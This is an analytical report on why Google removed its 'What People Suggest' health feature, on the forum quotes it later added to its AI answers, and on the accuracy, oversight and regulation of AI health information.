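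Sünkler and colleagues found that YouTube was the second most cited source for American health searches and concluded that AI Overviews favour user-generated media. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that in their health category, social media, forums and video sites made up 10.7% of the overviews' citations, compared with 26.7% of the links on the first page of results.

The different comparisons could explain much of this. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, while Deda excluded the video boxes that Google often puts there. YouTube can therefore be more common among an overview's citations than among the plain links, even if the overview contains less of this material than the whole page.

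#### Results that change with the model

An audit covers only the days on which its searches were run, and later results may differ because Google often changes the model behind AI Overviews. The AI company Oumi tested general-knowledge answers for the New York Times before and after one such change. Of 4,326 AI Overviews, 85% were accurate with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026).

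The links became less useful for checking an answer after the switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Combined with the accuracy scores, these figures imply that the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the test questions came from an OpenAI benchmark that itself contains errors. Those errors could distort the accuracy scores, but they are a weaker explanation for the decline in the links, since Oumi used the same method for both models.

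Of the health audits with known search dates, only the one on baby care and pregnancy took place while What People Suggest may still have been running. None sampled searches in January 2026, so how often health overviews were wrong at the time of the Guardian's investigation is unknown.

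## The removal and the explanations for it

The Guardian reported the removal on 16 March 2026, citing three unnamed people familiar with the decision and Google's confirmation. Later summaries of the report credit the three people with the news of the removal but not with a motive for it. According to Search Engine Journal, they also said that Google pulled the feature after a trial run. At the launch, Google said the feature was available on phones in the United States and did not call it a trial, although it labelled AI Mode an experiment that same month.

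Google's spokesperson said the company had removed the feature months earlier as part of "a broader simplification of the search results page", and that it had shared this publicly. Schoon quotes Google as saying the decision "had nothing to do with the quality or safety of the feature". Outsiders can check only the claim that Google shared the removal publicly. When the Guardian asked where, the spokesperson pointed to a post by John Mueller, a search advocate at Google Switzerland, according to TechSpot. The post appeared on 5 November 2025 on Search Central, Google's site for people who run websites.

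### The post of 5 November 2025

In the post, Google said it was retiring features because people did not use them very often, they were not "adding significant value to users", and "other advancements on the search results page" now got people what they wanted more smoothly. Google also expected the removals to make the page load faster. It did not name the features or mention health, forums or AI.

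Google had therefore announced a simplification in the post without saying that it would remove What People Suggest.

Site owners would not have learned of the removal either. Google promised to update them only when they needed to act on a feature that used structured data. What People Suggest was not a structured data type, so Google did not have to list it under that rule. The 5 November entry in *Latest documentation updates*, Google's log of changes to its guidance for site owners, covers only labels for practice problems, datasets and book actions.

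Google told reporters a little more, giving Search Engine Land several examples for *Google to remove more search features including practice problems, nutrition facts*. Search Engine Roundtable published a similar list in *Google Drops Support For More Structured Data Types & Search Features* (2025). Google had documented the previous round of removals, in June 2025, much better, listing all seven retired types in its own post (Google, 2025).

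| Round | What Google named | Where it named them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Labels for book actions, course information, fact checks ("Claim Review"), estimated salaries, learning videos, special announcements and vehicle listings | In its own post |
| November 2025 | The "Today's Doodle" box, nutrition facts, nearby offers and events, the status of local bikeshare stations, a selector for TV seasons, and labels for practice problems | To reporters, apart from the labels, which it also recorded in its change log |

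The difference has an ordinary explanation. All seven items in June were structured data types, and site owners had code and reports to update. In September, Google gave them a corrected database query to copy. When the Doodle box disappeared, nobody outside Google had to do anything.

What People Suggest is still an odd fit for the November round. Google described the items it named as examples of "small, organizational elements of the page", many of which had no official name. What People Suggest had a name, a launch at a company event and a custom-built AI model to screen its contents. But Google said the list was incomplete, so the feature's omission doesn't show that Google removed it for another reason.

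### The possible dates of the removal

Google wrote in November that it was "beginning to phase" features out, so some would have remained for weeks after the post. For example, Google posted a notice about practice problems on 5 November and deleted the guidance on 6 January 2026 because it no longer showed them. If What People Suggest followed a similar schedule, it disappeared between early November and mid-January. Google might also have removed it earlier and cited the November post as a statement of general policy.

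The date matters because the Guardian published its investigation of AI Overviews on 2 January 2026.

| Possible date of the removal | Fit with Google's account | Could the investigation have played a part? |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2025 | Weaker, because it comes before the post Google cited, although Google had been simplifying the page since at least June | No |
| 5 November to December 2025 | Good | The published article could not have |
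| First half of January 2026 | Good, if the removals took some weeks | Yes |

A removal in late December is a slightly less clear case than the table suggests. Newspapers normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so Google may have known about the investigation days or weeks before readers did. If Google removed the feature in November, it is unlikely to have known about the investigation by then.

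Even if the January investigation did not prompt the removal, safety concerns could still have done so, because people had been worried about AI health answers for much longer. When Google launched What People Suggest, Engadget's *Google is using AI to display crowdsourced medical information* noted that the company had not said how it would keep misinformation out. British health charities had put their complaints about AI Overviews in writing by May 2025, though it is unclear whether Google saw the document before it became public. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025), published a week after the November post, criticised AI Overviews for replacing a range of sources with a single, seemingly definitive answer. Its examples included someone asking whether they could take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Google's own staff could have had similar worries at any time.

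### Low use

If Google removed the box because few people used it, its internal figures should show that the box rarely appeared, that people rarely tapped it, or both. Google has not published these figures. The little evidence available from outside Google suggests low use.

The box appeared only on phones in the United States, some way down the page. Besides emergencies, Google barred suggestions about prescription drugs and medically prescribed care, such as preparation for an operation, according to Millenson. Those rules excluded many of the topics patients ask each other about. Millenson had trouble making the box appear, which is consistent with a feature that rarely appeared, though one person's experience does not measure usage.

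Google also had a good commercial reason to keep a popular health feature that brought people back to search. Millenson cites an estimate that 5–7% of Google searches are about health, enough to bring in billions of dollars from advertisements, and notes that chatbots were starting to draw people away from search. But the feature also cost money to run, because AI had to scan and screen material from hundreds of forums, so removing it makes more sense if its benefit was small.

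However, low use doesn't mean that people disliked the feature, because Google decides how often it appears. In the November post, Google wrote that most of the retired features "didn't trigger often and weren't interacted with much", which combines how often Google showed them with how often people used them when they appeared.

Suppose people make a million health searches on their phones. One box appears on 1% of the results pages, and 10% of the people who see it tap it, for a total of 1,000 taps. Another box appears on half of the pages, and 1% of people tap it, for a total of 5,000. The first box has a fifth of the use but is ten times as attractive to the people who see it. A company that ranked features by total taps would remove the first one. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

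Google's safety rules could therefore have led to the removal without anyone deciding that the feature was unsafe. Each subject Google barred made the box appear less often, which weakened the case for keeping it. A spokesperson could then truthfully say that Google removed the box to simplify the page, even though caution about health was a large part of why so few people saw it.

To test this explanation, an outsider would need to know how often the box appeared, what share of people tapped it, and how both figures compared with those for features Google kept. Google should have at least some of this data. The box also had a feedback button that let people mark a suggestion as helpful, unhelpful or incorrect. In May 2025, Millenson included What People Suggest among "user-popular features" but gave no figures for its popularity.

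### Replacement by other AI features

The third reason in the November post was that other parts of the page now did the job better. That description fits AI Overviews and AI Mode, which were both growing quickly in 2025. On some pages an overview already sat above What People Suggest, so people who read it might have had little reason to scroll further. Millenson also described a Northeastern University study of about 300 people, who tended to trust chatbots more than search results regardless of how credible the sources were. Google had reason to put its effort into features that answered questions in full sentences rather than a box of short links.

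If this explanation is right, people who used the box should have been able to get much the same thing elsewhere on the page after its removal. Google still showed forum threads, but as a list without a summary. AI Overviews did summarise, but Google had not presented them as a way to find out what other patients recommend. It did not add labelled forum quotes to its AI answers until May 2026, more than three months after the latest likely date for the removal.

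If Google had planned those quotes as a replacement, it left a long gap between the feature and the quotes. Or it may have decided that general health summaries were a good enough substitute. People who wanted a quick answer would probably agree, but those who wanted to hear from someone with the same illness might not.

Google routinely runs experiments on Search, and it could find out whether the box was redundant by hiding it from some users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. The box was redundant if users without it opened just as many forum threads and were just as satisfied, but not if they gave up or added "Reddit" to their next search. Google may well have run such a test before the removal, but it has not published any results.

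Little evidence supports a more cynical version of this explanation, that Google removed the box to make room for advertising inside its AI answers. According to PPC Land (2026), Google blocked ads within AI summaries for health searches, although ads could still appear above or below the summaries.

### Concern about safety

If Google had removed the feature for safety reasons, there would probably be signs of it, such as complaints about particular suggestions, tighter filters beforehand, or similar changes to other features that used forum posts. No such signs have come to light, though few people outside Google ever saw the feature. Google kept showing forum threads for health searches, and the later return of forum quotes is hard to reconcile with a decision that patients' advice was too dangerous to summarize.

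Google could, however, have found a fault in this particular feature. A screening model that let through one bad suggestion in every few thousand might be acceptable in a test but not in a permanent product. Google knew about the general risk, since it had put a medical notice on the "People's Insights" box that Search Engine Roundtable spotted in October 2024.

The spokesperson's denial is weak evidence against a safety motive, because Google had an interest in giving it whether or not it was true. Still, the denial specifically addressed safety when Google could have confirmed the removal without mentioning it, and it would embarrass the company if one of the three people familiar with the decision later contradicted it.

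The word "quality" in the denial is harder to interpret. Google said in November that the features it was retiring added little value for users, which most people would call a judgement about quality. The two statements are consistent if the spokesperson used "quality" to mean the accuracy of the suggestions. The spokesperson also said people find first-person perspectives on forums "incredibly useful". Google may have thought the posts were valuable but the box was a poor way to reach them.

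A change of leadership is another possible explanation, but Google's choice of a new chief health officer gives no reason to think that its health staff had turned against the feature. Karen DeSalvo, who had introduced What People Suggest, retired from the post in August 2025. Her successor, Michael Howell, had publicly defended the feature only a few months earlier. He told Millenson that it was a mistake to think only about removing misinformation, and compared this to a gardener who only weeds and ends up with a patch of dirt. He might have changed his mind, or the Search team might have made the decision without him.

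Internal test results, user reports of incorrect suggestions and the minutes of the decision would be the best evidence on whether safety concerns led to the removal. Without them, the fairest conclusion is that a safety motive is possible but nothing specific supports it.

### Headlines about a safety backlash

Several news sites went further. eWeek's article, headlined "Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash", has a section called "Why Google pulled it" that describes why critics thought the feature was risky and the January reports about AI Overviews. It gives no evidence that either influenced Google. The article reports Google's denial, but a reader who saw only the headline would assume that Google had given in to pressure.

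The public learned of the removal of What People Suggest after the January reports, but Google may have removed the feature before them. Android Authority overlooked this possibility when it called Google's explanation "a little too convenient". It argued that the feature had disappeared a few months after Google withdrew AI Overviews for searches about liver tests. Google withdrew those overviews in January 2026, and by its own account it had removed What People Suggest months before March. The gap of a few months is therefore between the withdrawal of the overviews and the news report of the feature's removal.

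Some coverage also greatly overstated the feature's audience. Sim wrote in *Google Removes AI Peer-to-Peer Health Recommendations Feature* that it appeared above the traditional search results and reached 2 billion people in a month. That description fits AI Overviews, not What People Suggest. The error makes the popular explanation, a safety backlash, seem stronger than it is, because a backlash would have been a very likely reason to remove a feature that gave 2 billion people a month medical tips from strangers.

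Search Engine Journal described a pattern of tighter controls on some of Google's health AI and said the removal "could point that way", but warned that Google's decisions in this area can change quickly.

### Fear of bad publicity and the lack of a notice

Google might also have believed that the feature was safe and removed it to avoid embarrassment. Journalists could easily write a headline like "Google gives medical advice from Reddit", especially after Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza. This explanation is compatible with Google's denial that the removal had to do with the feature's quality or safety. It is also compatible with low use, because Google would have had little reason to risk bad press for a feature that few people used.

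The main evidence that Google feared bad publicity is that it kept quiet about the removal. It did not name the feature in November, has given no date for the removal, and confirmed it only when a newspaper asked. But Google might also have kept quiet because it considered the feature too minor to mention.

Google often retires features without announcing it. Links to cached pages, one of its oldest tools, let people open Google's saved copy of a website. They began to disappear from results in December 2023, and Google confirmed the removal only on 1 February 2024, three days after the journalist Barry Schwartz asked, according to PPC Land. In November 2024 Google published instructions for opting out of Page Annotations, a new feature of its iPhone app. It deleted the instructions the following March, explaining that the feature was "no longer available". The change log has similar entries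 for an AI browsing feature and for the Follow feature in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Review Snippets For Healthcare* that review ratings seemed to have disappeared from the search listings of healthcare pages.

Google removes so many features without announcing it that its silence about this one is weak evidence of its motive. Suppose Google makes 90% of its routine removals silently, and all of the removals that it expects to be embarrassing. Someone who at first considered the two explanations equally likely would then raise the chance of embarrassment only from 50% to about 53% (1 ÷ (1 + 0.9)).

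The case for expecting a notice is that What People Suggest was more than a routine feature. Google presented this box of forum tips as part of an advance in health, at an event held for that purpose. It was part of the first of six items in the launch post, which ended with the claim that the updates showed "the potential of AI to transform health outcomes across the globe". That claim was about all six updates together, including a watch that detects the loss of a pulse and a tool for children's cancer doctors, though press reports in March 2026 often quoted it as if it were about What People Suggest alone.

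People who follow health advice also have more reason to know why it was removed than people who check the status of a bikeshare station. If Google had found that the feature suggested something harmful, anyone who had acted on the suggestion would have needed to know, whereas low use would have required no action from users. Google said nothing at the time, so users could not tell which was the case. One sentence in the November post would have told them and spared Google the suspicion it faced in March.

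Google's silence was therefore normal for the company, though poor practice for a health feature. It doesn't show that Google was hiding a fault. Evidence of a publicity motive would have to come from inside the company, such as messages showing that staff discussed press coverage before deciding to remove the feature.

Of the four explanations, low use has the most support, though all of it is indirect. Replacement by other AI features probably contributed, because a box is easier to remove when the content above it already seems to answer the question. Fear of bad publicity could also have made the decision easier, and outsiders cannot rule it out.

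### The Check Up in March 2026

Google held its next Check Up at Pier 57 in New York on 17 March 2026, the day after the Guardian's report. Howell, Google's chief health officer, introduced the event. Neither Google's (2026) list of sessions nor PPC Land's long account mentions What People Suggest.

The announcements were mostly about AI that uses a person's own information. Fitbit users in the United States would be able to add their medical records to an AI health coach and connect a continuous glucose monitor. Google and Included Health, a virtual care company, were preparing a nationwide randomised study of conversational AI. YouTube was adding an "Ask" button to some health videos so viewers could ask an AI tool about them. Google's charitable arm committed $10 million to organisations rethinking how to train clinicians to work with AI.

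For Search, the main subject was AI Mode. Hema Budaraju, who leads work on AI quality in Search, said that people ask Google more than a billion health questions a day and that these questions are now three times longer on average. People could now upload a lab report to AI Mode and get an explanation and questions to ask their doctor.

Google was promoting this new function only weeks after it withdrew AI Overviews for some searches about liver tests, so it was evidently not retreating from AI on health topics. The function may be safer in one respect, because an uploaded report often includes the laboratory's own normal ranges, which a general list on a results page can't include. But the AI also has to interpret a particular patient's results, which is a much more ambitious task than listing what other people suggest for eczema.

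## Forum advice inside Google's AI answers since May 2026

On 6 May 2026, less than two months after confirming that What People Suggest was gone, Google announced that its AI answers would quote people from forums. Budaraju (2026) wrote in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that AI Overviews and AI Mode would include "a preview of perspectives" from public online discussions, social media and other first-hand sources. Google would also add a creator's name, handle or community name to the links to help readers decide which discussions to open.

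Google's example was a search about photographing the northern lights, for which the answer might quote members of a photography forum on exposure time. Forum advice suits this question well because a reader can try a setting, look at the picture and change it a minute later, while a bad tip about an illness can take much longer to recognize.

AI Overviews already linked to some social media posts, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* (2026), so the direct quotation was new. Google presented it as one of five changes to how AI answers link to other websites. The others included suggestions for further reading and more links beside the relevant text. Google's post did not discuss health searches.

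Google announced a related format on 27 May in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. For some searches where people want insights from others, a short AI overview would lead into a carousel, a scrollable row of links to posts on forums and social media. The example was a search about a sea lion called Chonkers. Google said the carousel would arrive "soon" but gave no date.

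### "Expert Advice" and "Community Perspectives"

In the screenshot that Google supplied on 6 May, the quotes appeared under the heading "Expert Advice". They came from forums, WordPress blogs and Reddit, according to Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice*. Later that day Google told Engadget that the heading could vary. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* reports that it depends on the search and the response, and could also be "Community Perspectives".

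Google did not explain how its systems choose between the two headings. MediaPost criticised Google for not making clear how it decides who is an expert. The only hint was Google's phrase "people who have been there", which suggests that experience of a place or event is enough.

That is a reasonable standard for photographing the northern lights, but not for medicine. Under Google's own rating guidelines, a patient can write about coping with liver cancer, but information about treatment options should come from professionals. Putting "Expert Advice" above a patient's tip about treatment would blur that distinction. "Community Perspectives" would be a safer heading for any health search because it doesn't imply anything about the writers' qualifications.

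The username beside a quote rarely shows whether the writer is a rheumatologist, a patient or someone who sells supplements. The name of the community is often more useful, because readers can at least learn from it what the discussion was about and where to look for replies.

The heading could matter a great deal, as the glue tip of 2024 shows. Many readers would have suspected a joke if the tip had appeared with a Reddit username under "Community Perspectives". Under "Expert Advice", it would have been more misleading than in the original overview, which did not attribute it to an expert.

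### Themes and direct quotes compared

What People Suggest and the two formats from May 2026 all bring forum posts into search results, but their designs differ.

| | What People Suggest | Forum quotes | Perspectives carousel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 18 March 2025 | 6 May 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Subjects | Health | Any subject on which people seek advice from others | "Some searches" where people may want insights from others |
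| What the user sees | Themes of a few words, written by AI | Direct quotes | Links to posts |
| Attribution | None until the user opened a link | Creator, handle or community | Not specified |
| Placement | A separate box | Inside the AI answer | After a short AI overview |
| Links | To discussions behind each theme | To the full conversation | To the posts themselves |
| Availability | Phones in the United States | No limit to one country or device mentioned | No limit to one country or device mentioned |

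In 2025 Engadget described What People Suggest as a panel at the top of Google, but Millenson and 9to5Google had to scroll down to reach it.

Direct quotes preserve much of what the themes left out. In the invented arthritis thread, one person wrote, "Walking made my knee worse. I gave it up after a month." A reader can learn from this quote that someone tried walking, for how long and with what result, but can't learn any of that from the theme "walking".

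However, a theme can draw on dozens of comments, while a few quotes represent only a few people. Suppose 40 people discuss swimming for arthritis, of whom 30 found it helpful and 10 did not. If a system picks three comments at random, the chance that all three are favourable is (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38), or about 41%, and the reader would then see no sign of the disagreement. A system that gives priority to popular comments, as Reddit Answers does, could hide the disagreement even more often.

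The best design would probably combine the two, with a sentence on how opinions differ and a quote from each side. Google has not described such a design.

The position of the quotes also affects how people read them. What People Suggest had its own box, so users could tell other people's suggestions from the AI Overview. A quote inside an AI answer appears next to text that Google's model wrote, and readers may take the quote as support for that text, though it could just as easily contradict it. If advice to see a doctor about a swollen knee appears above the quote "mine went down by itself", the reader has to decide which to believe.

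In its two posts in May 2026, Google didn't mention applying a medical filter like the one Howell described for What People Suggest to the quotes or the carousel. One may exist, since Google didn't describe the earlier filter in its launch post either.

### Health searches

Neither of Google's posts says whether the forum quotes appear for health searches, and press reports on the announcement do not settle the question.

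There are reasons to expect the new format to include patients' accounts. Google wrote that people seek advice from others in "many searches", and surveys show that they do so about health. Google had also defended the value of patients' accounts in March, so it would have little reason to exclude them entirely.

Google has, however, taken precautions with this kind of content before. It limited forum posts in AI answers in May 2024, barred some medical subjects from What People Suggest and, as Search Engine Roundtable reported, put a medical notice on its "People's Insights" test. Google has not said whether it applies any of these precautions to the quotes.

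Google may also have chosen a compromise, such as showing quotes for questions about living with a condition but not for questions about treating it. That would match the rating guidelines, although a single search often covers both.

An outside team could fairly easily measure how often Google's AI answers to health questions quote named people or communities. It would send Google a few thousand health questions, record each AI answer and count those with such quotes. Counting headings would not work, because Google varies them. The team would also need to send questions on photography or travel on the same days, to confirm that Google was showing the quotes at all. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen health searches produced one, the true share for searches of that kind would very probably be below 0.1%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is then about 3 ÷ 3,000. Agnoli and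 colleagues collected more overviews than that within three days in September, so the work is feasible.

### Reddit's complaint and its falling visibility

Reddit is one of the main sources of forum advice in Google's results. On its earnings call of 30 July, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the "10 blue links" of ordinary search had brought great value to other websites and that AI Overviews had yet to have a similarly positive effect (Reddit, 2026). He also said that people want Reddit itself rather than a summary of it.

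Huffman argued that people increasingly consult groups of ordinary people instead of single authorities when making decisions, including decisions about health. Huffman said these people "have nothing to gain from you purchasing a product". That is an advantage over advertisements, but their advice about a drug can still be wrong.

Reddit had a financial interest in this argument, because it earns most of its money from advertisements to people who visit the site and was discussing the future of its data licences. It also summarises its own threads, and on the same call its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, praised its AI question function as "the best way to search Reddit". Huffman therefore seems to object mainly to summaries that keep people on Google, rather than to summaries in general.

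It is unclear how many visits other sites lose because of AI Overviews. A 2025 Pew study found that the overviews cut referrals to sites like Reddit by nearly half, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026), which relays a report by Ars Technica. Google replied that the study used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches.

By the autumn, Reddit's losses were larger. Visits from search fell "meaningfully" between July and September and by more than 1 million a week in October, according to the shareholder letter quoted in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Reddit warned that its daily user count of 130 million could fall by a low double-digit percentage before the end of the year. A 12% fall, for example, would mean nearly 16 million fewer daily users.

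AI answers are probably not the whole explanation. On their own, they would reduce clicks to Reddit without lowering its place in the ordinary results. But *Reddit Continues To Decline* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the site was also ranking for fewer and fewer searches by the end of November. Schwartz quotes the search consultant Glenn Gabe, who saw further drops in several countries after Google's November ranking update and noted that Reddit's AI-translated pages had suffered badly in recent updates. In July, Huffman had also mentioned a decline in machine-translated content.

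None of these sources gives separate figures for health. A loss of translated pages would mainly affect people who search in languages other than English, so it is weak evidence of what an American with eczema sees. The decline shows that Google can quote forums in its AI answers while giving the largest of them less room among the ordinary links. A reader would then see more forum advice as excerpts that Google's systems have chosen and less as whole threads.

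Reddit's response could matter more to patients than the rankings. It planned to push visitors to log in, which would end decades of free browsing, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026), which summarises a report by Platformer. Southern's *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'* (2026) also reports on a test of the login requirement.

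The main safeguard in both What People Suggest and the new quotes is a link to the full discussion, where other users may have corrected the advice. Someone who taps a quote about a swollen knee and reaches a login page may never see a reply recommending medical care that day. People with an embarrassing or stigmatised illness may be especially unwilling to create an account to read a thread. A login requirement would also make it harder for researchers to compare a quote with its source.

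Google's access to Reddit posts could also change. The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit was considering ending its licensing agreement with Google, according to PYMNTS. Asked about this in July, Huffman said the range of outcomes was wide and that training, ordinary links and AI Overviews were "all independent decisions". Reddit could therefore stay in ordinary search while restricting how AI answers use its posts, or allow AI answers to quote them on condition that the quotes bring people to the site.

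### Star ratings for healthcare pages

Google also appears to have stopped showing review snippets for healthcare pages, although it has not confirmed this. A review snippet is a short review excerpt or an average rating, usually shown as stars, in an ordinary search listing. In October Schwartz reported that Schema App, a company that helps organisations label their pages for search engines, had seen fewer of these snippets among its healthcare customers since late May. Some customers had a second drop in early August.

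Schema App tried several other ways of labelling the ratings, but none brought the stars back, so a change at Google is more likely than a mistake by the site owners. Schwartz also saw no stars in searches for doctors and dentists, except in the local results.

The first drop came in the same month as the forum quotes, but it affected star ratings, which record what patients think of a clinic or doctor. Forum posts contain advice about illnesses, so the drop is not evidence that Google was removing patients' advice from health search. Google may have decided that ratings on healthcare sites were unreliable, or it may have dropped another feature to tidy the page.

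### Harm that leaves no public record

If a forum quote in an AI answer led someone to stop taking a medicine, hardly anyone would be able to trace the cause. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true of AI health information in general. Advice from an AI system usually leaves no record outside the company that runs it, whereas a doctor's advice goes in the patient's chart, an injury from a drug can lead to an adverse-event report, and regulators can look at a misleading advertisement.

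A case report describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT because he wanted to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, when he was lucid enough to tell them, and they could not retrieve the conversation to see what ChatGPT had recommended.

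Such cases are hard to find because only the company can see the exchange, and a fluent answer gives the user no reason to complain. Someone wrongly reassured by an AI answer may never connect it with a diagnosis that comes months too late. DeVerna and colleagues add that the people who depend most on these answers, such as those without access to a doctor, are less likely to appear in studies or return for follow-up care.

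The argument is strongest for private conversations with a chatbot, which AI Mode resembles. It is weaker for AI Overviews because anyone can repeat a search and save the result, which is how the British charities documented the advice on pancreatic cancer. Hu and colleagues, whose audit the paper cites, checked overviews on baby care and pregnancy without Google's help. But such audits record only what the researchers saw, not how many patients saw the same text or what they did next, and a repeated search may return a different answer.

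Forum quotes are easier to check in one way, because the original thread may still be public. But DeVerna and colleagues warn that coordinated AI agents can make it look as though many independent people agree on a health claim. If such agents post on a forum, Google could quote one of them as a first-hand source, with a plausible username beside the quote.

Users of What People Suggest could mark a suggestion as incorrect, but those reports went to Google, which has not published them. Now that the feature is gone, nobody outside Google can run the searches again.

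### Remedies and what they would cost

DeVerna and colleagues propose giving people a right to records of their own health interactions with an AI system, so they can show them to a doctor. Companies would disclose how their models handle health questions and which exchanges they flag internally. Someone would collect and investigate reports of harm, as regulators do for drugs. The paper also calls for independent researchers to have continuing access to the deployed systems, because companies have little incentive to report problems when doing so would hurt them.

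A useful record of forum quotes would include the search, the date, the whole AI answer, the quotes and their links. The AI-written part alone would not be enough, since the harmful sentence might be in a quote.

The main drawback of wider access is the risk to privacy. Records of health searches can reveal a pregnancy, an addiction or a mental illness, and they are more likely to leak if more people have access. DeVerna and colleagues accept this and write that any rule must specify who gets access, to what and under which protections. Google could reduce the risk by storing the answers it shows for common searches, without any information about the users. Researchers could then find bad advice but not the people it had hurt.

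The paper also recommends that platforms treat health questions as a separate, higher-stakes category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. This would exclude most errors from forums, but also the accounts of daily life with an illness that patients value and medical societies rarely write. A narrower rule could require vetted sources for diagnosis and treatment and allow labelled quotes on coping. Google would then have to tell these kinds of questions apart, which is often hard.

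DeVerna and colleagues also want to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance, and to remove Section 230 protection for harmful health content that AI generates. Section 230 is an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, and whether it covers AI answers is unsettled. Strict liability could make companies more careful, but it could also lead them to refuse health questions. That would most hurt people who can't afford a doctor, and DeVerna and colleagues note that chatbots may be their only affordable source of advice.

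A German ruling suggests that the choice between themes and quotes could have legal consequences. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating untrue statements about certain publishers in its AI Overviews, according to DeVerna and colleagues. The court treated the statements as Google's own because the overviews evaluate, combine and rewrite existing material instead of pointing users to it. It also rejected the argument that telling users to check the results removes Google's responsibility. The ruling is preliminary and concerned reputations, not health.

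On that reasoning, a theme that AI writes from dozens of comments looks more like Google's own statement than an exact quote with a name and a link does. But Google would still have chosen the quote and perhaps labeled it "Expert Advice", so a court might not treat it as an ordinary search result.

### The European duty to assess risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large search engines, including Google Search, to assess the serious risks that their services create in the EU, including negative effects on public health. They must do this at least once a year, and also before they introduce a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

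The law does not require a regulator to approve each feature or check each answer, and the company does the first assessment itself. According to DeVerna and colleagues, compliance with the law's rules on researchers' access has fallen well short.

Google's posts in May 2026 don't list the countries where the forum quotes appear. SE Ranking's study showed that AI Overviews already answer health searches in Germany. If the quotes appear there too, any serious risk they pose to public health falls under the duty. What People Suggest didn't fall under it because Google offered the feature only in the United States.
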